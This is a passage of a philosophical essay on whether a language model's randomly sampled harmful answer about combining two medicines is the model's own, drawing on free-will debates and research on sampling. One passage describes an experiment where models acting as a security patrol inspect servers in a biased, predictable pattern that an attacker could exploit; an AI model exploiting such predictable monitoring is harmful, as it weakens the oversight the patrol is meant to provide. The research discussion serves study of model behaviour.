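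The conclusion is also about a contrast, so it leaves open whether "Yes" by itself came from the model in a way that makes it the model's own.

### A replay that anyone can run

Van Inwagen imagined God returning the universe to an earlier state. With a model, anyone can send the same prompt a thousand times, and developers routinely do so to measure how often it fails. Running the model doesn't change its weights, so each run starts from the same state.

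One objection that helps Alice does not apply to the model. Buchak argues in *Free Acts and Chance* that van Inwagen has no right to assume that the ratio of lies to truths would settle down over many replays. Alice might lie on the first replay, tell the truth on the next 9, lie on the next 90, tell the truth on the next 900, and so on, so that the proportion of lies swings between about 1/11 and 10/11 for ever. Nothing in the story makes such a record even unlikely, because the law of large numbers applies only if each trial already has the same definite probability, which is what van Inwagen was trying to prove. The model's probability of giving a harmful answer is definite, because the software computes the 0.03 before the draw and an engineer with access to the weights can read it off. In 1,000 independent runs one should expect about 30 harmful answers, and any count between 19 and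 41 would be unremarkable. In 100,000 runs the share will usually be within about a tenth of a percentage point of 3%.

Buchak also describes a kind of libertarian who thinks that an act can't be free at a time if it had a definite chance of occurring at that time. Such a libertarian would have to say that no sampled word is free.

The reruns show that the model, the prompt and the settings together produce a stable distribution of answers, but not what determined any one answer. We would see thirty harmful answers in a thousand whether a sampler picked each answer or a deliberating agent with a 3% chance of going wrong did. Balaguer and Pruss made similar points about replays of human choices.

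Finding out what made two runs differ requires looking at the mechanism, which is possible with a model. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a paper on when one system simulates another, defines a language model so that each token depends on the input, the tokens already produced and the random number for that step. If the input and the earlier tokens are the same in both runs, only the random number can differ.

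### Something does settle the answer

In the human cases, Pereboom's complaint was that nothing seemed to settle which decision the person made. In the medicine case, the random draw settles the answer. The draw was 0.98, and a draw of 0.42 would have yielded "No". This is a good contrastive explanation, but it isn't about medicines or, at least on the narrow definition, about the model. The luck now lies in which number was drawn.

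In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo describes a machine called the Randomizer, which is much like the one Christine switches on and is the closest match to a model's sampling in the literature on human free will. Its controls make a red light and a white light equally probable, and when a woman named Clara turns the key, it is up to nobody which one comes on. Shabo takes this to be uncontroversial. The hard part of his paper is showing that an undetermined human decision is like the red light coming on in the relevant respects, and he concedes to his opponents that human actions do not come from known randomizing mechanisms.

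A sampled word does come from a random draw, so the step in the luck objection that libertarians resist most already holds for the model. Libertarians reply on Alice's behalf that she acts in every replay and that she alone makes the choice, but these replies are harder to make for a model. Widerker and Schnall thought it misleading to picture Bob as finishing his work and then waiting to see how it turns out. That picture is accurate for the weights, which play no further part in producing a token once they have yielded its probabilities.

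Still, the light in Shabo's example has nothing to do with Clara's views, whereas the model computes the odds of "Yes" anew for each question and each token. The model is like the person who sets the Randomizer's controls. Whether the "Yes" is the model's own then depends on how much setting the odds counts toward making the outcome one's own, and there are good arguments on both sides.

### Why the "Yes" might be less the model's own

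Suppose the model does in some sense judge that the two medicines are dangerous together, and its training has given it something like a norm of telling people so. Both the judgment and the norm have had their effect once the probability of "No" is set at 0.97. The sampler then selects a token using only the probabilities and the draw, whatever the tokens mean. One person got the warning and another didn't because of that selection, which neither a state of the model nor a norm guided.

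Shabo's No Guidance Argument makes this verdict precise. He held that we can blame Christine for accepting the bet only if her belief that she ought to decline could influence which way she went when she was torn. Critics could answer that a belief may keep guiding a person while she chooses. That answer doesn't apply to a model, because the sampling function receives no information about beliefs or norms beyond the probabilities.

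The charge that the luck objection equivocates is also weaker when the objection is applied to sampling. Shabo reports Laura Ekstrom's complaint that van Inwagen uses "chance" to mean either that an event had a probability below 1 or that it happened unpredictably and without intention or purpose. Every undetermined act is a matter of chance in the first sense, but in Ekstrom's view only purposeless events clearly fall outside free will, and Alice's lie could be undetermined and still have a purpose. The sampler's selection was a matter of chance in both senses, because it had a 3% probability and no purpose of the model's played any part in picking "Yes" over "No".

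This verdict applies just as much to the true answer, since a draw of 0.42 has no more to do with medicines than a draw of 0.98. If the selection makes the "Yes" less the model's own, it does the same to the "No" that 970 people in a thousand receive, even though greedy decoding would have given them the same word. Anyone who excuses the model for the harmful answer on this ground must also withhold credit for the warnings.

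### Why nothing might be lost

On the opposite view, the sampler adds no content. It can draw only words to which the model gave some probability, at the odds the model set, and a model that had learned more about these medicines might have given "Yes" 0.03% instead of 3%. Much as Widerker and Schnall did with Levy's thief, a defender of this view can grant that nothing about the model explains why "Yes" came out rather than another answer, and still trace the "Yes" to the model's own dispositions.

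Another of Shabo's thought experiments can be used to support this side. Scientists secretly implant a Mini-randomizer in Clara's head, which scrambles the signals in her deliberation and makes each of her choices equally probable, whatever the odds would otherwise have been. This clearly takes something from her. An ordinary sampler at a temperature of 1, however, follows the model's odds exactly. The counterpart of the Mini-randomizer would be an extremely high temperature, which pushes the two answers towards 50% each no matter what the model has learned. If the Mini-randomizer is an intrusion because it overrides Clara's odds, then sampling at the model's own odds is not one.

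That is a real difference, but following the odds may not be enough. A pharmacist who is 97% sure that two medicines are dangerous together doesn't tell three customers in every hundred that the combination is safe. She warns all of them, perhaps adding that she isn't certain. If the model's 0.03 is a small doubt, then sampling turns it into an occasional flat falsehood, which is not how people normally express a judgment.

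The defender can answer that the 0.03 was never a degree of belief but a disposition to produce a word, which the model shows by producing that word about 3% of the time. There is some evidence that a model's probability estimates can differ from how often it produces each output. Models working as agents sometimes have to sample from a distribution, and Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that they fail to turn their internal probability estimates into outputs that match. Frontier models could convert a supplied random seed into the required distribution, but were unreliable without one. These experiments tested deliberate random sampling, not questions of fact, so they don't show what the 0.03 is. They do make it risky to infer a model's opinion from the probabilities of its words. If the 0.03 is only a disposition to produce a word, it is a weaker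 basis for ownership than a judgment would be.

The argument for "nothing lost" is therefore strongest if "own" means that the answer came from the model's character, broadly understood to include its bad habits, and weaker if it means that the answer expressed the model's judgment.

### Why there might have been nothing to lose

Keshet would reject the assumption behind both verdicts, that there is an owner. He sets out his argument, which concerns moral responsibility, in five steps:

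1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can undertake commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, which means states that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, lack both the states and the capacity.
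5. So these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The opening premise fits our ordinary practice. In Keshet's example, someone deliberately deceives another person, and the act expresses a commitment, even if a defective one. But the premise concerns responsibility, and an act may be attributable to someone under weaker conditions. The mother in Shoemaker's example never committed herself to caring about her murderous son, but on Shoemaker's view the care is still hers. One could therefore accept the premise and still wonder whether a "Yes" might be attributable to a system that isn't responsible for it.

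To explain intrinsic intentionality, Keshet describes a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks it is there. The thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Similarly, someone who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that she has failed to. Daniel Dennett offers the main alternative, that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them lets us predict its behaviour well. He calls this strategy taking the intentional stance. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting a system doesn't make its states meaningful to it. Nothing about sampling will resolve this long-standing disagreement.

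The third premise is less clear than it looks, because Keshet describes free will in two ways. He first describes it as the capacity to determine one's actions in a way that external causes don't fully account for. Later, he says it consists in responding to reasons and owning what one does, and doesn't depend on indeterminism as such. His argument relies on the later description, which also supports his best-known line about sampling, that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". That is surely right, but it only means that a random draw can't give a model ownership it didn't have. Someone who thinks the draw takes ownership away can still agree with it.

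The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Keshet supports partly by describing how models are trained. They learn to predict the next token of text that people wrote, and the software always gives them the true preceding tokens rather than their own guesses. He says that training does not use sampling at all, and concludes that the model learns without generating anything autonomously or correcting itself.

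This is true of the first stage of training but not of all later stages. *Interrogating artificial agency*, a paper on how to judge whether AI systems are agents, notes that ChatGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning with human feedback. In the usual form of this method, the model writes answers by sampling, a scoring system based on people's preferences rates them, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more probable. If a sampled "Yes" to a question like ours got a low rating during training, the probability of "Yes" fell. So the 3% may have been higher before many such corrections, and past draws helped shape the model's current dispositions.

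How much this weakens Keshet's argument depends on what he meant the claim to support. It refutes his claim that sampling plays no part in training and removes one reason for thinking that a model never learns from its own output. It doesn't show that the model's states mean anything to it, since software can change weights in response to a score without the model understanding why the answer was bad.

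Keshet gives further reasons for the premise. He argues, following John Searle, that manipulating symbols by rules is not understanding them and, following Stevan Harnad, that words defined only by other words never get a meaning of their own. He thinks models trained on images and sound have the same problem in a milder form. He also says that nothing in a model has a single point of view from which it could endorse or disown an output. Whether that is true depends partly on evidence about how models treat their own words. His reply to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, is less successful. He says that similar input-output behavior doesn't make a system's states meaningful, but functionalists care about how the states inside a system cause one another, so the reply largely fails to address their view.

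Keshet's argument doesn't depend on luck. He also applies it to methods that generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent. In the medicine example, if the software runs the question five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a final "Yes" falls from 3 in 100 to about 1 in 3,900. On his view, this doesn't make the result any more the model's own, because counting answers isn't recognising a reason.

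### Does the "Yes" pass List's test?

A more permissive account comes from the philosopher Christian List. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett and says that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
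- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

To decide whether a system meets his conditions for free will, List asks whether we explain it best by assuming that it does. He doesn't require consciousness. He thinks moral responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will, so he could accept Keshet's conclusion about today's models but reject the argument for it. They disagree mainly about agency. Keshet infers from the way models learn that they have only statistical patterns. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict tokens might come to have beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict. They think whether this has happened is largely an empirical question.

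List and Keshet agree that sampling can't count in a model's favour. List says that we shouldn't look for indeterministic algorithms or unpredictable behaviour when we ask whether a system has free will. The fact that a model could output either "Yes" or "No" therefore doesn't by itself give it alternative possibilities in the sense he needs. The explanations he has in mind assume that an agent faces several options, evaluates them in light of its goals and chooses one on that basis. The model's probabilities might count as an evaluation, but drawing "Yes" at random isn't choosing it on the basis of one.

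Under the third condition, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote that way, he would have kept his arm down, and with it, he would have raised his arm even if the circumstances had been slightly different.

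List doesn't apply the test to sampled words. To apply it, suppose that, after reading the question, the model is in a state that represents the medicines as dangerous together, and that it would have favoured "Yes" in the contrary state. Reruns with new random draws can serve as the test's similar circumstances.

| Answer | Candidate cause | Without it | With it, in similar runs |
|---|---|---|---|
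| "No" | The model's state | "Yes" becomes likely | "No" in 97 runs out of 100 |
| "No" | The draw of 0.42 | A fresh draw still yields "No" 97 times in 100 | "No" |
| "Yes" | The model's state | "Yes" becomes more likely, not less | "Yes" in 3 runs out of 100 |
| "Yes" | The draw of 0.98 | A fresh draw yields "No" 97 times in 100 | "Yes" |

The model's state comes close to passing the test as the cause of "No". It fails on a strict reading because three reruns in a hundred produce "Yes". But that reading seems too strict, since a committee member whose arm occasionally failed to rise would still be raising it intentionally whenever it did. As the cause of "Yes", the state fails both halves of the test, and the draw passes both. Unlike the transferred luck argument, then, List's test separates the two answers, attributing the warning to the model's state and the harmful answer to the random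 number.

The model's states gave "Yes" its 3% chance, and that chance changes as they do. Someone who thinks that nothing is lost could reply that this chance is the effect we should have picked. This dependence is a good reason to hold that the risk belongs to the model. But the person asking about the medicines received a word, and the test shows that the model's states did not make the difference to which word it was.

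A system can fail the test on one answer and still have free will in List's sense, just as a competent adult who knocks over a glass by accident is still an agent. List also advises against describing a system as a choosing agent when a simpler explanation does just as well, which is why he denies that a chess computer has free will. This particular "Yes" has a simpler explanation, which consists of two probabilities and a number.

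Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied similar conditions to agents built on language models in a 2025 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, discusses Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain their behavior is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. He doesn't claim that the agents have physical free will or that they are conscious. He also regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for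 having free will*.

Martela's conclusion is about whole agents over long stretches of behaviour, and his abstract doesn't discuss individual sampled words. In an interview with him, ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, the journalist explains that causal control means actions are "not random or externally coerced". Taken literally, that would exclude the sampled "Yes", but the wording is the journalist's and may be stricter than Martela intends.

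Unlike the medicine chatbot, his agents also make plans and revise them in response to feedback, which matters for List's test. If an unlucky token sent a Minecraft agent to the wrong place to look for wood, it could notice that it had no wood and try somewhere else. Its goal might then explain how it ended up with wood, even though a random draw explained the detour. The goal would pass both halves of the test for the result, though perhaps not for each step on the way. A chatbot that gives a one-word answer about two medicines can't correct itself in this way unless the conversation continues before the person takes them.

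## Does it matter where in the process the random draw falls?

The Minecraft agent can recover from an unlucky draw, but a one-word answer leaves no later step for correcting one, so chance may do more damage at some points than at others. Philosophers have studied this question for human choices because libertarians about free will need chance somewhere in decision-making and have to say where it would do the least harm.

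### Chance before the judgment

Dennett's 1978 essay *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* begins with a case in which chance lies outside the person. Someone sits at an "answer box" with Yes and No buttons and Yes and No pedals, and answers easy questions, such as whether fish swim. Once a minute, a randomizer containing radium lights up an instruction to use either the buttons or the pedals. Even a physicist with perfect knowledge of the person could not predict whether they will answer with a finger or a foot, but anyone can predict that they will answer yes to the question about fish.

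Dennett then supposes that chance breaks ties inside the person. A shopper who wants a can of tomato soup faces several hundred identical cans, and a random event in her nervous system might settle which one she takes. Similar events might settle the timing and style of almost everything we do. Dennett thinks this would be harmless but no help to libertarians, who would not be relieved to learn that a murderer's decision to kill was determined and only the path of the blow was random.

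Dennett's own proposal is that chance affects which considerations occur to a person before she decides. In his example, Jones has to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and they lead her to accept Swarthmore. After accepting, she thinks of a seventh and realises that it would have led her to choose Chicago. Dennett supposes that nothing determined whether she would think of it in time. A "consideration-generator" produces thoughts partly at random, and Jones discards some, weighs the others and decides accordingly. She would have had reasons for taking either job. Dennett calls it insane to want chance to operate between a person's verdict and her action instead, like a coin flip.

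Dennett also thinks his model explains why we feel that we author our decisions. Someone who gets a long division right can take credit for accuracy, but someone who constructs a proof in geometry has made something, even if thousands of schoolchildren found the same proof before her. Dennett follows the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and one to choose among them. Philosophers therefore call such views Valerian.

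Alfred Mele developed a similar idea in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, which Bob Doyle's Information Philosopher chapter *Alfred Mele's Modest Libertarianism* quotes at length. Mele separates external indeterminism, which is chance in the world around an agent, from internal indeterminism, which is chance among the events within her that lead to action. He thinks the external kind does not give libertarians what they want. He thinks the internal kind could help them most by affecting which beliefs and desires come to mind while someone deliberates.

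Mele argues that an agent has no less control if some thoughts come to mind by chance, because even in a deterministic world nobody controls everything that comes to mind. Her most relevant beliefs could still be certain to come up, with chance affecting only the indirectly relevant ones. She can also reject a thought, give it little weight or look for further considerations, so she can sometimes counteract bad luck such as a misleading thought. Mele calls this view modest libertarianism and offers it without endorsing it.

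In a later book, Mele describes chance at the other end of the process. As soon as an agent judges that some act is best, a tiny roulette wheel in her head assigns a large segment to deciding on that act and smaller segments to the alternatives. She decides on whichever option the ball lands on, which is almost exactly how a sampler works. He says that a landing in the large segment is partly luck, but not *just* luck.

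### Kane's complaint

Robert Kane, who wants the choice itself to be undetermined, thinks Dennett and Mele put chance too early. According to Information Philosopher's *Objections to Two-Stage Models*, also by Doyle, Kane objects that once the last new consideration has come to mind, the agent's character, reasons and motives determine what she will choose, however soon she decides. He accepts the model for everyday practical deliberation but thinks moral and prudential choices need something more, which his account of two simultaneous efforts is meant to supply.

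Randolph Clarke, whom Doyle quotes, makes a similar complaint. Incompatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can't both be real, believe that a person can't do otherwise if events before her birth determine her act. Clarke argues that, by the same reasoning, she can't do otherwise once her own judgment has determined it. On the Valerian view, she might have acted differently because a different thought might have come to mind earlier, but Clarke objects that a thought's coming to mind is not an exercise of her control.

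Kane's complaint has little force against a model that reasons first, because nobody needs its answer to stay open until the last token. Clarke's point about where the difference arises still applies. If one person gets "Yes" and another gets "No" because of a stray consideration, chance still determined who got which answer. Someone defending early chance therefore can't claim that the model settled which of them got the warning, and has to rely on what the model does with a consideration after it comes up.

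In his doctoral thesis, *Free Will and Luck*, Harrison (2005) argues that we have as much control under determinism as under indeterminism, but that only indeterminism lets us own our actions, so owning them requires some exposure to luck. If that held for models, random sampling might help make their outputs their own. But the argument assumes that determinism rules out ownership, which compatibilists reject.

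### Three places in a model's answer

Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, so a random draw can fall in at least three places in a reply to the medicine question. It can affect which considerations appear in the reasoning, select the answer token, or select between two wordings of the same answer. Dennett and Mele were writing about people, and neither discusses these cases.

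Until now "Yes" has had a 3% chance at a single token. Suppose instead that in one run out of ten, the draws bring up a misleading consideration, say that pharmacies sell both medicines without a prescription. When the reasoning contains it, the model answers "Yes" 21% of the time. When it doesn't, the model answers "Yes" 1% of the time. The total is

$$0.1 \times 0.21 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.021 + 0.009 = 0.03$$

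The people asking still get about thirty harmful answers in a thousand, but now 21 of the thirty come from the hundred runs with the misleading consideration. At the 1% rate, one of those 21 would have occurred anyway. So about twenty harmful answers depend on the consideration, and about ten are slips that would have happened without it. The same total can also arise with all the chance in one place:

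| Where chance enters | Misleading consideration appears | "Yes" when it appears | "Yes" otherwise | Total "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the answer token | Never | – | 3% | 3% |
| In the reasoning and at the answer | 10% | 21% | 1% | 3% |
| Only in the reasoning | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |

There is a good case that the "Yes" in the bottom row is more the model's own than the "Yes" in the top row. Someone who asks why the model gave the top-row answer can learn only that the draw was 0.98. If she asks about the bottom-row answer, she can learn that the model took over-the-counter sale as a sign that the two medicines are safe together. This is a bad reason, but it is about medicines, and on Angela Smith's test it makes sense to ask for a justification. The bottom-row answer also passes List's test, because the model always says "Yes" with the consideration and never says it without.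 Dennett's remark that either of Jones's decisions would be intelligible afterwards applies here too.

The bottom row also shows that ownership is not a compliment. A model that always falls for the misleading consideration judges worse than one that falls for it 21% of the time, and for that very reason its "Yes" says more about how it judges. Developers could correct such a model by making the consideration rarer or by training the model to weigh it properly. Dennett makes a similar point about moral education, which he thinks could change the odds of various considerations occurring to someone without determining which ones do. (All this assumes that the written reasoning influences the answer, which researchers can test by resampling the reasoning.)

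The middle row is harder to judge, and it is closer to how models work. In Dennett's picture, chance supplies thoughts, and the person then assesses them without any further involvement of chance. A model has no separate stage without chance. The sampler draws every token of the misleading sentence, the reasoning that assesses it, and the answer, as well as the token that ends the reasoning.

So the 21% is an average over the ways the reasoning can continue, not a measure of a single act of weighing. Suppose half of the misled runs go on to mention a known interaction between the medicines, and their chance of "Yes" falls back to 1%. The other half don't mention it, and their chance is 41%, which makes the average 21%. Mele's deliberator could counteract a misleading thought by looking for other considerations, but here a draw also decides whether the correction appears. If it doesn't, the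 last draw still decides between "Yes" at 41% and "No" at 59%.

Mele could reply that people are in a similar position, because on his proposal chance also affects whether the correcting thought comes to mind. He also says that compatibilists may accept causes that only make their effects probable, so he doesn't need a stage of assessment that is free of chance. The difference between a person and a model would then be one of degree. A draw matters only to the extent that the probabilities allow different outcomes. If the reasoning so far gives the next token a probability of 0.9999, the draw will almost always select that token, so the reasoning almost entirely determines the result.

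On this view, the twenty harmful answers that depend on the misleading consideration are more the model's own than the ten bare slips, because something the model wrote about the medicines raised their probability twenty-one-fold. They are less its own than the "Yes" in the bottom row, because the same consideration led to "No" in 79 runs out of 100. If each later step were as open as the last one, the sentences in the reasoning would follow one another by accident, and moving the draw earlier would have gained little.

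### Picking a wording

A draw that selects between "No, don't combine them" and "No, they're dangerous together" seems harmless, like the soup cans. "Picking and Choosing", a paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, explains why. In *Cass Sunstein*, an interview about his influences, Sunstein describes their distinction by saying that we choose when we decide for reasons, and we pick when we are indifferent and just take one.

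In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) distinguishes picking from choosing by whether your preferences are symmetrical, not by how important the decision is. If someone offers you one sweet from a bowl of identical ones, you can only pick, because you have no reason to prefer one over another. A decision with a great deal at stake can also be a pick if the reasons on each side are equal.

On this view, if the model aims to warn the person and two sentences do that equally well, drawing one at random takes nothing away, because no reason favours either. The warning is just as much the model's own whichever sentence comes out. The answer token is different. The reasons for "No" and "Yes" are far from balanced, so the answer called for a choice, and the sampler only made a pick.

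The probabilities alone don't show which kind of case it is. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected papers, reports her and Morgenbesser's point that a shopper who always takes the left-hand can need not prefer it. She may have adopted the habit because she is indifferent. Similarly, a model might give one wording a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 without anything that counts as a reason for the difference, and the random draw between them would still be harmless.

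Some differences of wording matter. A patient may ignore a warning that something is "not recommended" but heed one that it is "dangerous". Dennett notes that Nixon's resignation in 1974 was predictable, though its manner was not. He says most of what followed did not depend on the manner, but some later actions might have. Whether a random draw between wordings is a mere pick therefore depends on how the wording affects the reader, and a model that treats two phrases as equivalent may be wrong.

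Some evidence suggests that chance plays a larger part when people pick arbitrarily than when they choose deliberately. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, recorded the brain activity of 18 people who were shown pairs of charities. In some trials, the charity the participant chose would receive $1,000. In others, both would receive $500 whichever key she pressed. Participants' choices matched their own earlier ratings 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time when it didn't. A slow build-up of electrical activity, the readiness potential, preceded the arbitrary key presses but was absent before the deliberate ones. The researchers used a model to interpret this activity as random fluctuations that accumulate until they trigger a movement, driving arbitrary decisions but not deliberate ones. The sample was small, and the findings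 are consistent with that interpretation but don't prove it. An ordinary language model sampler, by contrast, applies the same procedure to "Yes" and "No" as to two synonyms.

A person can also decide in advance how to break ties, as the shopper did with her left-hand can. Ullmann-Margalit called these second-order decisions and, according to Pettigrew, used the idea to explain the presumption of innocence. Society settles beforehand what happens when the evidence is balanced, so that juries don't break ties haphazardly. A developer also makes a second-order decision by turning sampling off, or leaving it on, for questions about drug safety. The model doesn't make that decision, though in other cases it does.

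### When the model is asked for a random result

A user may tell a model to flip a coin, or a task may require unpredictability. Peter Stone's work helps separate these cases from ordinary sampling. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011) distinguishes picking from selection by a formal lottery such as a coin toss. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists four ways to decide when reasons don't settle a choice: randomizing, picking, deferring and judging. Someone who tosses a coin to choose a restaurant has a reason for tossing it but no reason for choosing the restaurant that comes up. We can attribute to her the decision to let the coin decide. If a pharmacist tossed a coin over the two medicines and said "Yes", that answer would be hers in the same way, and people would blame her for tossing the coin at all.

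A model can own a random result in this way only if it can carry out the lottery it has decided on. Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this by asking models to draw a single value from a stated distribution, repeating the request in 1,024 separate calls, and comparing the results with that distribution. The models included Google's Gemini and the open Qwen3 family. The distributions included whole numbers from 0 to 9, decimals between 0 and 1, and the bell-shaped normal distribution.

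All four models in the main comparison failed on all three targets. Statistical tests showed that a correct lottery would have practically no chance of producing such lopsided results. The models favoured particular numbers, such as 7 and 42. When asked for one item from "left, right, up, down, fire", a model tended to give "up", but when the researchers reordered the list, it tended to give "left" or "right". When Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions, they usually put the correct answer at C. Changing the temperature or the cut-offs didn't solve the problem.

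In one experiment that shows why this matters, researchers told a model to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. Against a model that did this, an attacker who knew its habits would succeed 75% of the time, because three of the four servers go uninspected. The three Gemini models in the test could state the right policy, but each almost never inspected one of the servers, so such an attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

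The source of the bias is relevant to whether the output is the model's own. The researchers read off the probabilities that models gave to each digit from 0 to 9 when asked for a random one. Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit and 31% on another. Its base version, which had gone through only the first stage of training, gave every digit between 5% and 14%. So the later training, which also shapes a model's conversational character, may have made the bias much worse.

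The model's dispositions largely explain which digit the biased lottery produces, while nothing about the model would have explained the result of a fair one. Oddly, this makes the biased result more the model's own, in the sense of "own" that covers character and bad habits. It is not more the model's own in the sense that covers judgment, because the model had represented the task as giving every digit an equal chance, and its habit interfered with that.

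Models did better when the randomness came from outside them. Given the number 0.639 and asked for one of seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 fell in the fifth and correctly answered "purple". Gemini models that could run code called a standard random-number function, but repeated runs gave the same results, perhaps because the software environment had fixed the seed. Telling them to seed the generator from the current time helped, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so. When a random-number tool works, a model that calls it is in much the same position as the person with the coin, because it has a reason for using a lottery and the lottery determines the result.

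### Part of the system, or a device attached to it?

Gu and colleagues describe the step that samples each token as external to the model. That suits their purpose, and there are reasons to accept it more generally. An engineer can replace the sampler without changing the weights, and the same sampler works with any model. The patrol experiment adds another reason, since a model that could use the sampler should be able to inspect four servers equally often.

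If the sampler is a device attached to the model, every draw is external indeterminism in Mele's sense, and its effect depends on where it falls. A draw between wordings is like Dennett's answer box, which chose whether the subject used a finger or a foot but did not affect the answer. A draw on the answer token is like a box that chooses the answer itself, and it would be strange to credit the subject with that choice. A draw in the reasoning is like a stranger slipping notes to someone who is thinking. She doesn't own the notes but may own her response to them. The comparison is imperfect because the sampler can pass on only sentences the model was already disposed to write, in proportion to the strength of each disposition.

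There are also reasons to count the sampler as part of the system. Without some way of selecting tokens, there would be no reasoning or answer to own. The model's failure to direct the sampler is not a decisive objection, since people can't direct the random fluctuations in their neurons. That failure may also not be permanent, as Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers learned randomness through specific training.

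On this broader view, the draws in the reasoning look much more like thoughts coming to mind, as Dennett and Mele supposed, and the system that draws a misleading consideration also weighs it. The broader view makes less difference to the draw on the answer token. Mele's roulette wheel was inside the agent's head, and he still thought that where the ball landed was partly a matter of luck. If the model judged that the answer was "No" and the sampler produced "Yes", chance intervened after the judgment, whether or not the sampler counts as part of the system.

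Being part of the system is also different from being controlled by it. Gu and colleagues propose giving models a separate sampling tool that keeps track of its own state between calls. The tool would clearly be an add-on, but a model could call it when a task needed randomness and not when somebody asked about medicines. The built-in sampler is more plausibly part of the system, but it runs at every token whether or not there is any reason to randomize.

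## Is a rare output less the model's own than a common one?

The random draw has nothing to do with medicines, but the probabilities of the answers do. One might therefore say that the model's own contribution is its output distribution, which is the same whether the draw is 0.42 or 0.98. A single answer would then be the model's own to the degree that it is typical of the distribution. In the medicine example, "No" at 97% would be almost entirely the model's own, and "Yes" at 3% hardly at all.

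To apply this view, we have to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose the model writes an ordinary warning of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability of that exact text is 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. Every long answer is rare in this sense, so typicality has to depend on what an answer means.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. They asked the question several times, grouped answers that imply one another, and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as the answers spread over more meanings. They wanted to detect what they called confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail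 such as the random seed can change them. They distinguished these from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained the mistake.

On the distribution view, the consistent error would be the model's own and the confabulation mostly would not. The sampled "Yes" is a confabulation by this definition, since it is wrong and depends on the seed, but it would usually go undetected. If the model answers ten times, there is about a 74% chance (0.97^10) that every answer is "No", which makes the measured entropy zero. Even the exact entropy is only 0.13, compared with 0.69 for an even split (using natural logarithms). High entropy shows that the model has no settled answer, but on the medicine question the model has one and still gives the opposite answer about thirty times in a thousand.

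A low probability also doesn't make an answer untypical. Asked to name a cat, a model might give each of fifty names a probability of 2%. None of those names is common, but none is untypical of the model either. "Yes" at 3% looks untypical only because "No" has 97%. The view works better if an answer's typicality depends on how its probability compares with the probabilities of the alternatives.

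### Rare but revealing

We can sometimes learn more about a person from a rare act than from common ones. Suppose a club treasurer keeps honest accounts in twenty-nine years out of thirty and steals in the other, the only year when nobody audits the books. That year may be the best evidence we have of what he is like.

The distribution view can account for the treasurer. His conduct in the audited years shows little about what he does when nobody is looking, and he stole in the one year when nobody was. A model's prompt corresponds to his situation, so we should ask how typical an answer is for the prompt that produced it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Suppose the harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000, averaged over all the ways people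 ask about the two medicines. Every phrasing might carry that same chance, or one phrasing in 100,000 might produce the harmful answer every time. A company counting complaints couldn't easily tell these cases apart, but in the second the harmful answer is the model's typical answer to that phrasing.

An answer that is rare for its own prompt is a harder case for the view. Suppose that once in 100,000 runs of the same question, the model writes a sixty-token paragraph that recommends taking the medicines together, cites an invented clinical trial and advises the reader not to bother a pharmacist. A sampler that picked evenly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce any particular token once in 100,000 picks, so a lone "Yes" at that rate could be a trace that training never removed. The same sampler would produce a particular sixty-token paragraph once in 10^300 runs, and the rate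 would still be negligible if we counted every paragraph to the same effect. So the weights must contain something that holds the paragraph together. The draws may have picked an unlikely opening, but most of the tokens after it must have been fairly probable.

A rare paragraph of quack medical advice is much more informative about a model than its frequency suggests. It might show only that the training data included a good deal of quack medicine, which the model can imitate, and it wouldn't prove that the model has a hidden wish to mislead anyone. But whether the paragraph reflects imitation or such a wish, the model had learned it before the paragraph was sampled. The frequency of an output is useful evidence of what a model is disposed to do, but a poor measure of how much a particular output comes from the model.

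### Does a system that leaves a 3% chance own it?

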